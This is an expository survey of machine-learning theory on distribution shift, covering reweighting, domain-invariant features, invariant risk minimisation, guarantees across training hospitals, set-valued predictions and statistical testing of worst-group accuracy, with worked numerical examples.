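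Reweighting the source data to resemble the target, which Cai and colleagues suggest for covariate shift, can do harm when the covariate-shift assumption is false. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give a pair of examples, shown here with convenient numbers. Source patients have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the correct label is 1 below 70, 0 from 70 to 90, and 1 above 90. All target patients score above 90. Among rules that predict 1 below a threshold t and 0 above it, ERM chooses t = 70, which has a 10% source error. Reweighting counts only the source patients above 90 and chooses t = 100. The learner sees the same data whether or not target patients have the same labels as source patients with the same scores. If they do, ERM is wrong on all of them and reweighting on none. If the target labels are all 0, the results are reversed.

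### Features that look alike across domains

The adaptation bound suggests a way to train a network for a new domain. One part of the network turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and a classifier uses only these features. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, D is zero, and a low source error then seems to be enough. A common version of this method trains a second network to predict the domain from the features, and trains the part that produces the features to make this prediction impossible.

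The flaw is that alignment can increase λ, which is now the total error of the best classifier that uses only the features. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. The label is 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere, so an interval rule is perfect on both domains. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input aligns the domains perfectly, since both are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the source label is now 1 above 0.5, and the target label is 1 below 0.5. Any prediction is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so every classifier's two errors add up to 100%, and lowering the source error raises the target error.

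This alignment happens to be a bad one, and another might have matched the right halves. When the labels have different frequencies in the two domains, however, no perfect alignment avoids error. Zhao and colleagues prove that

err_S + err_T ≥ ½ (d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T))²,

where Y stands for the labels, Z for the features, and d for the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The theorem requires two possible labels, an input that determines its label, one classifier for the features of both domains, and a distance between the labels at least as large as the distance between the features.

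A simpler argument applies when features are perfectly aligned, meaning they have the same distribution in both domains. Suppose 10% of source patients and 50% of target patients are ill. A classifier using these features must report illness for the same share p of patients in both domains. Its error is at least |p − 10%| on the source and |p − 50%| on the target. These errors add up to at least 40%, so the larger one is at least 20%. The theorem's formula gives a weaker lower bound of about 7% on the sum. It gives zero for the interval example, where alignment is unsafe even though both label frequencies are 50%.

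Zhao and colleagues also trained such networks to transfer between three collections of digit images with different digit frequencies. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. The fall is consistent with their theorem, but alignment that pairs the wrong digits could also cause it.

Alignment can also remove information that the classifier needs. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that the remaining features may be adequate for the source but not for the target. Aligning the features separately for each label is a natural fix, and Zhao and colleagues recommend work in this direction, but it needs its own assumption because the target labels are unknown.

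### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, start from several labelled training domains and keep something else constant. In their example, 80% of the cows in one set of photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. Pasture is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in every domain. The best way to use it differs between the two sets, while the shape of a cow is equally informative in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore looks for features Φ for which one classifier w is optimal in every training domain:

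minimise Σ_e loss_e(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising loss_e(w∘Φ) for every training domain e.

Suppose x₁ has variance v, y is x₁ plus noise of variance v, and x₂ is y plus noise of variance 1. The training domains have v = 10 and v = 20. The best linear prediction of y from both inputs gives x₂ a weight of 10/11 in the first domain and 20/21 in the second. From x₁ alone, the best weight is 1 in both. A predictor that uses only x₁ keeps working if x₂ becomes meaningless in a new domain, but ERM would not find it because its training loss is higher. Group DRO, which minimises the worst loss over the training domains, would not find it either. It amounts to ERM with some weighting of the two domains, and however they are weighted, the resulting predictor gives x₂ a large weight.

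The guarantee for IRM covers linear models with unlimited data. Suppose y is a linear function of some stable variables plus independent noise, and the m observed inputs are linear mixtures of stable and spurious variables. Suppose also that the features are r independent combinations of the inputs. If there are more than m − r + m/r training domains and they differ enough from one another, features that are invariant across these domains are invariant across all domains in the model. With 100 inputs and 10 combinations, this requires more than 100 training domains. Arjovsky and colleagues report that they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear features.

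*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a related model for classification. When the observed inputs are a linear mixture of the stable and spurious features, IRM finds the best invariant classifier if there are more training domains than spurious features, apart from degenerate cases. If the number of domains is equal to or smaller than the number of spurious features, IRM selects a classifier that uses spurious features.

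An example with two training domains and two spurious features, a and b, shows how this happens. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a stable feature equals the label plus noise. In domain 1, a is 3 times the label plus noise, and b is the label plus noise. In domain 2, the multipliers are swapped. All the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The sum a + b equals 4 times the label plus noise in both domains, so the best way to predict the label from it is the same in both, and it passes the invariance test. IRM combines the sum with the stable feature and reaches 99.9% accuracy in training, compared with 84% for the stable feature alone. In a new domain where the multipliers are −3 and −1, the same classifier's accuracy is about 1%. IRM would have excluded the sum if that domain had been in the training data.

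For nonlinear predictors, the number of training domains alone does not guarantee good performance on a new one. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features near the training domains and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With 1,000 spurious features, it can match the best invariant predictor on all but a trillionth of the training data, so the penalty that IRM uses in practice barely changes. Suppose there are ten training domains, and the new domain's average features are over 4.2 times as far from theirs as a typical example is from its own domain's average for its label. Then the predictor matches ERM on more than 99.9% of the new examples, and its error is about 97% if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough. The theorem proves that the training objective permits such a predictor, but not that training will find one. Kamath, Tangella and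 colleagues (2021) observe in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction also needs domains that barely overlap.

Their own counterexample has two binary inputs, a digit's shape and its colour. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain. Colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one training domain, 75% in the other and 10% in the test domain. The losses below are half the squared difference between the prediction and the label, which is +1 or −1.

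| Predictor | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 75% | Colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear classifier | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Practical versions of IRM approximate the linear version, which checks only whether multiplying all predictions by a constant would reduce the loss in any training domain. Some predictors that depend on colour pass this check in every domain. More training domains do not help if colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in all of them. ERM and both versions of IRM still assign the same labels here, because shape decides the sign of the prediction, so each has an error of 10% in every domain, but their confidence is misplaced. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these frequencies, practical IRM and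 ERM had about the same test loss, although IRM had done clearly better with the frequencies that Arjovsky and colleagues used.

Even exact IRM can choose the wrong invariant predictor. In another example, two predictors are invariant across all domains. One has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, and the other has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies by domain. If θ is negative in every training domain, IRM selects the second predictor because its training loss is lower, but its loss approaches 0.50 in the worst new domain.

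Several assumptions would make the method work, at least partly. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, it works if the relationships are linear and there are more training domains than spurious features. Kamath and colleagues instead assume that the domains form a family whose probabilities are analytic functions of some parameters, so their values on a small range determine them everywhere. With finitely many inputs and labels, almost any two training domains then identify all the invariant predictors, provided the learner enforces the exact condition, though it may still choose the wrong predictor among them. Continuity is too weak an assumption, because the family can change direction outside the training range. The method could also work if the training domains covered nearly all possible domains, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM or DRO to do just as well then.

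### A benchmark without target labels

In November 2026, Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, returned to the setting with labelled source data and unlabelled target data and proposed a new target for the learner. The shift multiaccuracy error of a predictor h is

M(h) = max over f in H of (Pr_T[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − Pr_S[y ≠ f(x)]).

If M(h) is small, h disagrees with each f on the target at most slightly more often than f is wrong on the source. The formula uses no target labels, so a learner can estimate M(h) and try to reduce it. When the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, the condition becomes a form of multiaccuracy with the classifiers in H in place of groups.

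The link to the target error takes two steps. Let f be the best shared classifier. Then err_T(h) ≤ err_T(f) + Pr_T[h ≠ f], and by the definition of M(h), the last term is at most err_S(f) + M(h). Hence

err_T(h) ≤ M(h) + λ.

A multiaccurate predictor h trained on the source has an M(h) of at most a small ε plus a divergence. The divergence here is the largest increase, from source to target, in the disagreement between h and any f in H. Unlike the older bound, this one has no separate term for the source error of h.

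In the earlier example, patients have identical records and three in ten return to hospital. Let H contain only "always return" and "never return". At a new hospital, the records are the same but every patient returns. The divergence is zero, and λ is 70%, achieved by "always return". ERM predicts "never return" and is wrong for every patient. A predictor that says "return" at random for 30% of patients has M(h) = 0 and a 70% error, equal to the new bound. However, if the new hospital were like the old one, this predictor's error would be 42%, compared with 30% for ERM. The better guarantee can therefore reduce accuracy when nothing has changed. It may also require a randomised classifier, as Stavropoulos notes.

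The benchmark is most useful for learners that can reject the target data. In testable learning with distribution shift, a learner either outputs a predictor or rejects the target data, and with high probability it must output a predictor when the inputs have not shifted. The earlier definition required that predictor's target error to be at most λ plus the best source error in H plus ε. If there is no shift and the best error is 10%, this bound is 30% + ε. Requiring M(h) ≤ ε instead lowers it to 20% + ε.

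Hardness results from ordinary agnostic learning also apply under the stricter definition if H contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, because any efficient learner that meets the definition then yields an efficient agnostic learner for the same source inputs. For linear boundaries in m features with normally distributed source inputs, Stavropoulos shows that algorithms that use the data only through averages need at least about m^(c/ε) time, for some constant c. The best known algorithms take about m^(C/ε²), for another constant C.

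None of this removes λ, which the 2010 theorems show is unavoidable in the worst case. In the example with odd and even numbers, "always 0" has a shift multiaccuracy error of zero, so a learner may accept it. Its target error is either 0% or 100%, and one labelled even number would be enough to determine which.

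## How many training domains a promise about new domains takes

A developer whose training data covers only adults cannot guarantee anything about a classifier's performance at a children's hospital. The developer can promise more if the training hospitals are a random sample of all the hospitals that might use the classifier. If 10% of those hospitals treat only children, a sample of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of including none of them. If only 1% do, the chance is about 61%. Random sampling can therefore support a promise about most new hospitals, but not about every one.

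Dwork, Hu and Shao work out how many training domains such a promise requires. As before, the learner's error may exceed τ on at most a fraction γ of new domains. They also assume that some classifier in H has an error of at most τ − α on every domain, for a margin α. They assume nothing else about how the domains are related. If τ is 30% and α is 10 percentage points, some classifier in H must have an error of at most 20% at every hospital.

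Their min-max learner picks the classifier whose highest error on the training domains is lowest. ERM on the pooled data can pick one with a higher worst-domain error. In their toy example, one classifier has a 30% error on every domain, while another has no errors on half of the domains and a 50% error on the rest. ERM picks the second because its average error is 25%, and adding domains does not change this. The min-max learner picks the first as soon as the sample contains one domain where the second has a 50% error.

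Suppose for now that the learner knows each classifier's exact error on every training domain, and that H contains 1,000 classifiers. If a classifier misses the target at more than 10% of all hospitals, the probability that it meets the target at all 94 randomly chosen hospitals is below 0.00005. The chance that any of the 1,000 classifiers misses the target that often but still meets it at all 94 is therefore below 5%, so 94 hospitals are enough for γ = 10%. A million classifiers would need 160 hospitals. Most classes are infinite, but many of their classifiers meet and miss the target on the same domains, so the number of domains needed depends on the number of different patterns of success and failure.

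### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork, Hu and Shao measure the variety of these patterns the way the VC dimension measures the variety of labellings. H shatters a set of domains if, however the set is divided into two parts, some classifier in H has error below τ − α on every domain in one part and above τ on every domain in the other. The domain shattering dimension s is the size of the largest set that H shatters.

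One example is the set of rules "raise an alarm if the blood pressure is above t", with τ = 30% and α = 5 points. In clinic A, every patient needs an alarm; 40% have a pressure of 135 and 60% have 200. In clinic B, 20% of patients have a pressure of 125 and need an alarm, 20% have 145 and don't need one, and 60% have 200 and need one.

| Threshold t | Error in clinic A | Error in clinic B |
|---|---|---|
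| 120 | 0% | 20% |
| 130 | 0% | 40% |
| 140 | 40% | 40% |
| 150 | 40% | 20% |

The four thresholds produce all four combinations of error below 25% or above 30% at the two clinics, so the class shatters the clinics even though its VC dimension is only 1.

The margin limits how many clinics can be shattered. Shattering s clinics takes 2^s thresholds. Between each threshold and the next, at least one clinic must switch between a low and a high error, and a switch requires more than 5% of that clinic's patients to lie between the two thresholds. Each clinic can therefore switch at most 19 times. Eight clinics would need 255 switches but could make only 152, so the dimension is at most seven. Halving the margin raises this limit to eight.

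Dwork, Hu and Shao prove that s is at most of order d log(1/α) for any class of VC dimension d, and that some classes and families of domains reach this order. Their proof replaces each of the s domains with a sample of about s/α² patients, which is enough to estimate the errors of all 2^s classifiers to within α/2. The errors of any two of these classifiers differ by more than α on some domain, so the two label the pooled patients differently. A class of VC dimension d can label n patients in at most about (en/d)^d ways, so 2^s cannot exceed roughly this number when n is the number of pooled patients, which limits s.

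The dimension then determines the number of training domains. With k of them, about k^(s log k) patterns cover everything that the classifiers in H can do on these domains, and the argument for 1,000 classifiers carries over. The share of new domains on which the learner misses its target is, with probability 1 − δ, at most of order

(s log² k + log(1/δ)) / k.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs about s/γ domains.

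For the lower bound, Dwork, Hu and Shao give each of the s shattered domains a twin. The twin contains the same patients with their labels reversed, mixed with patients that every classifier in H labels correctly. A classifier that does well on a domain does badly on its twin. With τ = 30% and α = 10 points, every possible classifier has an error of at least 22% on one of the two. If only one domain from each pair exists, a learner that has not seen it has to guess which one it is. When the shattered pairs make up a fraction 4γ of all domains, the learner must draw at least s/(16γ) domains to see enough of them.

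This lower bound does not exactly match the upper bound, because it applies to the stricter target of just under 22% and relies on twins that may not belong to the original family. Without the twins, the problem can be easy even when the dimension is large. For example, if no two hospitals share any inputs, a learner that knows the family can use the best rule for each hospital's inputs without seeing any training data.

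For d = 100, α = 10 points and γ = 10%, a developer needs about 2,300 training hospitals in the worst case. Few developers have that many, but the number falls sharply if hospitals are similar. If no classifier's error differs by more than α between any two hospitals, one training hospital is enough, because an error of at most τ − α there means an error of at most τ everywhere. If hospitals fall into 20 kinds and no classifier's error differs by more than α between hospitals of the same kind, the dimension is at most 20 and about 200 hospitals are enough. The developer cannot easily check which case applies, because the dimension is hard to compute and depends on domains nobody has seen. The learner can run without knowing s, τ or α.

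The exempted fraction γ can include every hospital of one type. If 5% of hospitals treat only children, a classifier can fail at all of them and still satisfy a guarantee that covers 90% of hospitals.

### Sources that are not a random sample

Large research hospitals supply much of the data for medical classifiers, and a rural clinic is not a random draw from the same population. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu therefore study a problem they call adversarial domain generalisation, in which an adversary chooses both the k source domains and the target.

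The symbols change meaning here. Now α is an error that some classifier in H stays below on every source, and β is a larger error at which the learner draws the line. The strict benchmark is the set of classifiers in H whose error is at most β on every source. The learner's classifier f must satisfy

err_T(f) ≤ max_{h in benchmark} err_T(h) + ε, for every target domain T.

The learner is compared with the worst member of the benchmark because the source data give no reason to prefer one member to another. The promise is therefore strong only when the sources are informative enough to exclude the bad classifiers. In the earlier example, two blood-pressure rules agree on adults and disagree on children. Suppose that rule 1 is correct. If no source has treated a child, both rules belong to the benchmark, and the promise for a children's hospital is an error of at most 100%. If children make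 up 30% of the patients at one source, rule 2 has a 30% error there. With β = 15%, this excludes rule 2 from the benchmark, and the learner has to do nearly as well as rule 1. If children make up only 10%, rule 2 stays in the benchmark.

Any member of the benchmark meets the requirement, so the learner only has to find one. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that the number of labelled source examples this takes in the worst case is, up to logarithms,

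kd · β/(β − α)².

With α = 0.05, β = 0.15, k = 50 and d = 100, that is about 75,000 examples, again ignoring constants. Lowering β to 0.07 raises the fraction from 15 to 175 and the total to 875,000, because error rates of 5% and 7% are much harder to tell apart than 5% and 15%.

Good performance on known domains takes only about (d+k)/ε² examples, but the classifier that achieves it may be a vote or a random draw that behaves unlike any member of the benchmark on a new target. The hard case in the proof shows why the product kd appears. Suppose the candidate classifiers are a huge number of yes-or-no laboratory tests. One good test has an error of α at all 50 hospitals. The others form 50 blocks, one per hospital, and the tests in each block have an error slightly above β at that hospital and α at the rest. At the target, the good test is always right and the others are right half the time.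 To find the good test, the learner must rule out every block, which takes about d · β/(β − α)² examples from each hospital.

The relaxed benchmark also admits classifiers with an error above β on up to a fraction γ of the sources. The cost becomes

(d/γ) · β/(β − α)²,

which no longer contains k. For γ = 0.1, the 75,000 examples fall to about 15,000, and with 500 hospitals the comparison would be 750,000 to 15,000.

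The learner needs less data because it now has to exclude only classifiers that fail at many hospitals. One of their algorithms picks a hospital at random, draws a small batch of patients from it, and records a failure for each classifier whose error on the batch is above the midpoint of α and β. After many repetitions, it returns a classifier with the fewest recorded failures. In the example, this takes about 1,000 batches of 15 patients, again ignoring constants and logarithms. One batch is a crude test, but a classifier that fails at more than a tenth of the hospitals accumulates failures quickly. Under the strict benchmark, a classifier that fails at just one of 50 hospitals must also be excluded, and random batches rarely come from that hospital.

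The relaxed promise is weaker because the benchmark is larger and its worst member may be worse. If only five of the 50 hospitals treat children, rule 2 fails at those five, so it stays in the relaxed benchmark and makes the promise worthless for a children's hospital. Relaxation makes sense when the few hospitals where a rule fails have faulty data, but not when they are the only ones that resemble the target.

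Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that in the worst case a small labelled sample from the target, such as a few patients from the new hospital, does not reduce the order of the source requirement. The requirement persists until the target sample reaches about d/ε², or 10,000 patients for d = 100 and ε = 0.1, which is enough to learn from the target alone. If every member of the benchmark is perfect on the target, the corresponding number is d/ε, or 1,000. In these hard cases, the number of candidates grows exponentially with d. A small target sample can still be valuable when the sources have left only a few candidates, as in the example with odd and even numbers, where one labelled target example decided between the two remaining possibilities.

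The relaxed benchmark also reduces the number of labels needed when the domains are random draws. For d = 100, the 2025 method needs about 40,000 labelled patients at each hospital to estimate the errors of all classifiers to within 5 points. The relaxed method needs about 15,000 in total, regardless of the number of hospitals. The number of hospitals must still grow with the domain shattering dimension, and relaxing the benchmark adds about γ to the share of new hospitals where the classifier may miss its target.

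### Predicting a set of labels

A prediction set can list several labels. Guaranteeing that it includes the correct one is a weaker guarantee and easier to meet, but the sets are useful only if they are short. For the two hospitals that disagree on 30% of their patients, a predictor that lists both labels for those patients and one label for the rest always includes the correct label, and its sets contain 1.3 labels on average.

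Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, ask for high recall on nearly all new domains. A recall of 90% means that, among the patients with any given true label, the predicted list contains that label at least 90% of the time. Tsibulsky et al. prove that with unrestricted domains and at least two input features, linear rules can produce every pattern of success and failure on arbitrarily many domains. Success on any number of training domains therefore guarantees nothing about new ones.

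This is compatible with the finite bound of order d log(1/α), even though linear rules have a finite VC dimension, because the two results differ in the margin between success and failure. In the construction by Tsibulsky and colleagues, that margin shrinks exponentially with the number of domains. For ten domains and a 90% target, a failing domain has a recall of 89.998%. If only a recall clearly below 90% counts as failure, the bound by Dwork, Hu and Shao applies to each label separately, since missing a label is an ordinary error on the patients who have it.

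Tsibulsky and colleagues instead restrict the domains. They assume that the inputs with a given label follow a normal distribution in every domain, with the same covariance matrix up to a scale factor. With m features, m + 1 numbers then describe a domain for each label, m for the mean and one for the scale. A linear rule meets the target on a domain if a linear function of these numbers is at least zero. Domains therefore behave like points in ordinary classification, and linear rules cannot shatter more than m + 1 of them for any one label. With L labels, about L²m/ε² training domains are enough that if a rule meets the target on all of them, it misses the target on at most a fraction ε of new ones. For two labels, ten features and ε = 0.1, that is about 4,000 domains, ignoring constants and logarithms.

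The experiments used neural networks on data from the WILDS collection, where the theorem's assumptions may not hold. One method, SET-COVER, trains a network to keep its lists of labels short while reaching 90% recall on every training domain. Another, a robust form of conformal prediction, sets a threshold for each training domain and lists a label if its score passes any of these thresholds.

On tissue slides, with each patient as a domain, ordinary training met the 90% target for 63% of new patients and SET-COVER for 71%, with a typical list length of 1.05. The conformal method met it for 93%, but with 1.79 labels out of a possible two, so it usually listed both. SET-COVER helped more on satellite images with three kinds of land use, where it raised the share of new domains meeting the target from 8% under ordinary training to 72%, with only 1.10 labels per image. More than a quarter of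 the new domains still missed the target.

### Patients per hospital

One patient from each hospital is not enough for a promise about nearly all hospitals. The earlier classifier makes no errors in half of the hospitals and has a 50% error rate in the rest. A million patients from a million random hospitals are a random sample of the pooled population, so we can use them to estimate the overall error rate of 25%, but we can't tell that the errors are concentrated in half of the hospitals. With several patients per hospital, we can see the errors cluster.

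The number of examples needed from each domain depends on the method. The 2025 learner needs about d/ε² patients from each hospital, where ε is the accuracy of its error estimates. Tsibulsky and colleagues' method needs about m/ε² examples of each label in each domain. In Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu's method, the batch size does not grow with d.

*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) proposes a formula in which the number of examples needed per domain falls as the number of domains rises, but never below a floor. With Zheng's illustrative constants and a target error that averages 10 points above each domain's Bayes error, the formula gives 142 examples per domain for ten domains and 59 for 100, with a floor of 50.

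The formula comes from an upper bound on the error, so it cannot establish a floor below which a learner would fail. Zheng also drops a positive term while solving for the number of examples. For ten domains, the formula gives 142 examples per domain, but the bound falls to 10 points only at about 275.

A more basic flaw is that the proof of the bound assumes the classifier with the lowest pooled error does at least as well, on average, as a separate best classifier for each domain. In fact, the separate classifiers do at least as well, because each has to suit only its own domain. For the two hospitals that disagree on 30% of their patients, the bound approaches zero with more data, while the average excess error of any shared classifier stays at 15 points or more. Even a corrected version would limit only the average error over new domains, and it would still contain a term for their distance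 from the training domains.

### Assumptions and promises

The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Result | Assumption | Promise for new domains | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwork, Hu and Shao | Domains are random draws, and one classifier has an error of at most τ − α on all of them | Error at most τ on all but a fraction γ | s/γ domains, with s at most of order d log(1/α) |
| Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, strict | One classifier has an error below α on every source | Within ε of the worst classifier that has an error of at most β on every source | kd · β/(β − α)² examples |
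| Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, relaxed | One classifier has an error below α on every source | The same, but the worst classifier may exceed β on a fraction γ of sources | (d/γ) · β/(β − α)² examples |
| Tsibulsky and colleagues | Domains are random draws with normally distributed inputs, and a linear rule meets the recall target on all training domains | Target recall for every label on all but a fraction ε | L²m/ε² domains |

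The random-draw results tell a buyer the promised error in advance, but the buyer can rely on it only if their hospital belongs to the population the developer sampled. The adversarial results apply to any buyer, but calculating the promised error requires labels from the buyer's own hospital. Unlabelled records can still show that a promise is weak. If two members of the benchmark disagree on 40% of the new hospital's patients, one of them has an error of at least 20% there, so the promised error cannot be below 20%.

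## What a test set can show about the worst group

A developer can measure a finished classifier's error on labelled examples held out from training. The number of examples needed does not depend on the VC dimension or the training method. But a claim about the worst group applies to every group, so the test set needs enough examples from each.

### Labelled examples per group

Suppose the developer draws n random examples from one group. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error is more than ε away from the true error with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With k groups, the chance that at least one measurement is that far off is at most k times as large. To keep this chance below δ, each group needs

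n = ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

examples. For 20 groups, a margin of 2 points and 95% confidence overall, that is ln(800)/0.0008, or about 8,400 labelled examples per group and 167,000 in total. If every measured error is within 2 points of the truth, the true worst-case error is at most 2 points above the highest measured one.

The margin affects the required sample size far more than the number of groups does. Halving the margin to 1 point raises the requirement from about 8,400 to 33,400 examples per group, while going from 20 groups to 1,000 raises it only to about 13,200. The formula also allows for error rates near 50%, where chance variation is largest. If error rates are around 5%, a normal approximation gives about 1,100 examples per group. Rare groups still require large samples, because a random sample needs about 840,000 people to include 8,400 from a group with a 1% share.

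When groups overlap, their measurements share examples and tend to be wrong together, so adding up the groups' separate chances of error overstates the chance that at least one measurement is wrong. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) instead uses the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test set to estimate how the measurements vary together. The method can bound the disparities of many groups at once, even infinitely many, and either flag groups with poor performance or certify that performance is adequate.

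### A worst group with 87 examples

Most public test sets are far smaller than these numbers require. MultiNLI is a common test of language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). Classifiers tend to predict "contradiction" when the pair contains a negation word such as "never", so researchers divide the data into six groups by label and by whether the pair contains such a word. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with a negation word.

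The test set used in *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has 87 examples from this group. Their best method for one network was right on 73.9% of them, compared with 62.1% for ordinary training. The standard error of the higher figure is √(0.74 × 0.26 / 87), or 4.7 points, so the 95% margin is about 9 points either way. The 1.74-point spread they report is the variation between three training runs tested on the same 87 examples, so more runs would not reduce the 9-point margin.

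Both methods were tested on the same pairs, so the comparison between them can be more precise than either score. The new classifier got about ten more pairs right overall, but the two accuracies don't show how many of the old one's errors it corrected or how many new errors it made. If it corrected ten and made no new errors, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p = 0.002). If it corrected 20 and made ten new errors, the evidence of an improvement would be weak (p = 0.10).

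The usual formula for the margin, which relies on a normal approximation, is unreliable in very small groups. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 20 patients, the formula gives an error of 0% with a margin of zero. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to 16%. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for testing medical models, uses this interval for accuracy. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) studied a related quantity, the gap between two models in a subgroup. In its simulations, the normal approximation was very inaccurate for very small subgroups and improved from about 200 patients.

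Another option is to use data from similar groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) fits one regression to the performance of all groups and obtains useful estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. This works when a group's attributes predict how well the classifier does on it. If the classifier does much worse on elderly diabetic women than their age, illness and sex would each suggest, the regression can hide the problem by pulling their estimate towards those of other groups.

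Small samples also make it easy to mistake a lack of evidence for a guarantee. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model when the confidence intervals for the groups' disparities contain zero. Suppose a classifier is right on 74% of a group of 87 and on 82% of everyone else. The interval for the difference is roughly 8 ± 9 points, so the group would pass, and a smaller sample would make passing easier. But passing doesn't put an upper limit on the group's error, which a worst-group guarantee requires.

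### The lowest of several noisy scores

The lowest measured group accuracy is on average below the true worst-group accuracy. This is because it can't exceed the measured accuracy of the group that is truly worst, and that group's measured accuracy equals its true accuracy on average.

Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy on each of 20 groups, and the test set has 100 examples per group. Each measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of 4 points. On average, the lowest of the 20 will be about 72.5%, and the gap between the highest and the lowest will be about 15 points, even though the true accuracies are equal. If the developer retrains the classifier to help the lowest-scoring group and tests it on new data, its measured accuracy on that group will probably rise to about 80% even if the retraining had no effect.

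Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the same problem affects most common summaries of group differences. For the variance between groups, they derive the exact relation:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

In the example, the true variance is zero and the measured variance is about 16 squared points. Subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance removes this bias. An ordinary bootstrap increases the bias, because it adds a second round of sampling noise to the noise already in the data. The lowest accuracy in a bootstrap sample would average about 69%. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the sampling variance twice when they use the bootstrap. On a standard income-prediction dataset, uncorrected measures showed significant differences between groups, but their corrected measure did not.

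Model selection inflates the measured accuracy on the worst group. Suppose a developer trains 50 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 74% on the hardest group, and keeps the one that scores best on 87 validation examples from that group. If the 50 scores varied independently, the winner's score would average about 85%. In practice, the scores are correlated because the classifiers share the validation examples and make many of the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.75, the winner's score would still average about 79%, about five points above its true accuracy.

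A separate test set removes this bias. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), for example, selects runs by their worst-group accuracy on validation data and reports their worst-group accuracy on test data. The bias returns if researchers keep choosing methods by their scores on the same public test set. Alternatively, the developer can make the validation set large enough to cover every comparison. For 50 classifiers and 20 groups, k in the formula is 1,000, so 13,200 examples per group keep every measurement within 2 points of its true value, including those for the selected classifier.

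### How many new domains to test

A guarantee about new domains requires testing enough domains as well as enough examples. Suppose a classifier misses its error target at 5% or more of all hospitals. The chance that it meets the target at all of n randomly drawn hospitals is at most 0.95ⁿ. This bound first falls below 5% at n = 59, so a developer needs to test 59 hospitals without a failure to say with 95% confidence that the classifier misses its target at fewer than 5% of hospitals. If the developer plans in advance to allow one failure, the number rises to 93.

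If a classifier succeeds at all five hospitals where it is tested, the result supports only the claim that it would fail at fewer than 45% of hospitals. Success at all ten of ten lowers that limit to 26%. The calculation assumes that the classifier was fixed before the test and that the hospitals are a random sample of those where it will be used, so testing it in fifty-nine departments of one hospital network would not meet the second assumption.

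The calculation assumes each hospital's true error is known. If the error is estimated from a sample of patients, the developer can count a hospital as a success only if its measured error is at least 5 percentage points below the target. With 600 patients per hospital, a hospital that misses the target then has at most a 5% chance of passing. If 5% of hospitals miss the target, a random hospital fails the test with a probability of at least 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%, so 62 successes in a row are enough. That takes about 37,000 labelled patients, and the classifier's measured error must be at least 5 points below the target at every hospital tested.

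### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Testing is harder when nobody has listed the groups. If any set of people counts as a group, the error on the worst fraction α of people depends only on the overall error. Li, Namkoong and Xia (*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, 2024) therefore follow Duchi and colleagues in defining subpopulations by chosen attributes Z, such as age and race. They write μ(z) for the average loss among people with attributes z, and estimate the average of μ over the fraction α of the population where μ is highest.

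A test set contains each person's loss but not μ. A misclassified patient has a loss of 1 even if the classifier is right for 70% of patients with the same attributes, so choosing the people with the highest losses would only pick out the mistakes. The method of Li and colleagues has four steps, shown here for two halves of a test set:

1. On the first half, train a second model to predict the classifier's loss from Z.
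2. On the second half, find the fraction α of people with the highest predicted loss and average their predictions.
3. Add the average difference between the actual and predicted losses of these people.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

With 10,000 patients and α = 10%, step 2 selects 500 of the 5,000 patients in the second half. If their average predicted error is 22% and their actual error is 26%, step 3 raises the estimate to 26%. The result is close to the measured error of a real group of the chosen size, but another group of that size could have a higher error. If the second model selects the wrong patients, the estimate will tend to be too low.

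Li and colleagues prove that this mistake becomes negligible compared with sampling noise if the second model improves fast enough as data accumulate. Their finite-sample bounds grow in proportion to 1/α, so halving the size of the subpopulation doubles the possible error. A developer can also set an acceptable loss and find the smallest α at which the worst subpopulation still meets it.

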